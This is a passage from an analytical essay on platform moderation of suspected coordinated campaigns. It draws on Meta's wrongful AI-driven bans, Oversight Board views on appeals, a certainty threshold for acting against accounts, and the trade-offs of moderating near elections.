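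Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) attributes the suspension of the No Kings coalition's account to an AI tool's reading activity. The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026) likewise reports that the tool had read at roughly four times the speed of a person. Meta apologized. It had not accused the coalition of running fake accounts, but the case is still a warning about behavioral signals, because the activity that triggered the system involved no posting, and organizers increasingly use AI tools for routine work.

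Reporting in July 2026 described people who lost accounts for other reasons. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation that included Camille Hanson, who teaches English from Portugal to nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She got them back only after the Times intervened. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let people review appeals.

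Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about, and that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. Both percentages are relative, so they don't show how often either the AI or the staff make mistakes. If the 13% refers to mistakes per decision, Meta would still make more mistakes in total once its number of decisions rose by more than about 15%.

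These bans are better evidence of what happens to people after a mistake than of how often Meta mistakes a real group for a campaign, because none of them concerned coordination. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, received more than 750 public comments on the case in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The board reports that many came from users who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or could not appeal. The commenters chose to write in, and the board did not check their stories. It cannot take appeals from banned users under its current rules, and it considered this ban only because Meta referred the case. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quotes board member Michael McConnell, who called the appeal mechanisms "opaque, impractical or unavailable".

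If an automated appeal uses similar software to review the same evidence, it will probably repeat the original mistake, just as two signals can fail together. A person who asks the account holder for an explanation adds new information.

### Choosing a response

How sure a platform needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let H be the harm of acting against an organic account and B the harm that acting against a campaign account prevents. Acting does more good than harm when the chance that the account belongs to the campaign is above

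H / (H + B)

If wrongly removing a real person is 19 times as bad as leaving one fake account in place, the platform should be at least 95% sure an account is fake before removing it. If a milder step would harm a real user as much as it would prevent harm from a fake account, 50% is enough. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but a detector with a precision of 21% clearly shouldn't remove anyone by itself.

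The formula treats accounts one at a time, while investigators usually act on groups. Even at 95% precision, one in 20 flagged groups is not a campaign, and acting against it could silence a whole protest movement. Large groups of old accounts with real audiences deserve more checking than the average score suggests.

| Response | What a mistake does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce reach | Hides a real person's posts, perhaps without their knowledge | Two signals with different causes |
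| Label | Accuses a real person in public | Proof of whatever the label states |
| Remove | Costs someone their audience, contacts or income | Joint operation and false identities, confirmed by a person |
| Publish | Blames the wrong operator or exposes real users | Evidence about the operator that outsiders can check |

People can't appeal a penalty they don't know about, so a platform that reduces an account's reach on moderate evidence should tell the account holder and set an end date. Labeling an account a "suspected influence operation" can require more evidence than reducing its reach, because readers may take the label as a verdict. A narrower label, such as the country an account operates from, requires proof of only that fact.

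Removal is hard to justify without evidence of deception, since joint action is legal and common. A temporary suspension is a middle option between removal and leaving an account alone. In a case about threats against a journalist, the Oversight Board criticized Meta for having no such option for severe violations and suggested a long suspension with an end date where there are mitigating circumstances. Temporary suspension might suit suspected campaigns even better, because investigators can use the time to look for evidence about devices, payments or identity.

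Naming an operator requires the most evidence. Evidence that accounts share an operator can fail to show who the operator is, and Twitter has had to correct at least one attribution. A platform can leave the operator unnamed and still publish what it knows about the network's domains and methods, so that other companies can search for them.

Human review is worthwhile before any step the platform can't easily undo. Reviewers can check whether the accounts belong to one party, employer or fan club, and whether anyone is pretending to be someone else. Antonakaki and Ioannidis caution against using any of the detectors they tested without such review, partly because the detectors' mistakes fell so unevenly across political communities. Reviewers also make mistakes, particularly if they see only the evidence that led to the flag, so they should look at each account's full history.

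The Oversight Board also wants platforms to give detailed reasons for a ban, disclose whether automation or a government request played a part, let users explain themselves in writing, and have people review borderline cases before a ban. In campaign cases, platforms can fairly object that detailed reasons teach operators what to change. They could tell the account holder which rule applied and what kind of evidence they used, but keep the exact indicators for the reviewer. In the EU, according to Notebookcheck, the Digital Services Act also lets users take a ban to an independent dispute body and doesn't allow platforms to decide internal complaints by automated means alone.

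### Near an election

Some people think platforms should accept weaker evidence as an election approaches. A campaign might need only a few days to spread a false story, and removing its accounts after the vote would not undo the effect. This raises B in the formula, so the required certainty falls. The Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Meta Election Integrity Letter* (2026) expresses a related fear that Meta has weakened its safeguards by cutting fact-checking teams and automating internal risk assessments. But it also cites current and former employees who think AI is ill-suited to nuanced decisions, which is a reason not to let software act on thin evidence.

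The opposing view is that H rises too. The No Kings account was restored after 90 minutes, but the coalition had still lost the busiest part of its day. If an election triples both H and B, the required certainty stays the same.

Detectors probably also make more mistakes in election season, because real people post the same slogans, links and clips at the same moments, as members of Congress did after the State of the Union address. A platform that keeps its usual cut-off will already be acting on weaker evidence without deciding to.

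Even accidental errors can look like interference. In Brazil's 2026 presidential election, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts to favor his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta denied bias and blamed technical errors, but Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts faced more restrictions. Bolsonaro's campaign later also complained of unfair treatment. Lula won, but if he had narrowly lost, the restrictions would have made the result much harder for his supporters to accept.

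Acting on weaker evidence is easiest to justify when a campaign is reaching many people and the platform can reverse its response within hours. It is hard to justify for campaigns like the data-center bots on X, because most of those bots got no engagement and removing them prevents little harm. Platforms would do better to keep the usual standard of evidence for removals and review cases faster. Meta told the Brazilian court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

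Protest groups and volunteers would need the same promise, and keeping it takes staff. By June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company aimed to automate at least 90% of the work for some types of violation by the end of the year. In an October report that Wallace quotes, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue calls relying mainly on such systems during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition".
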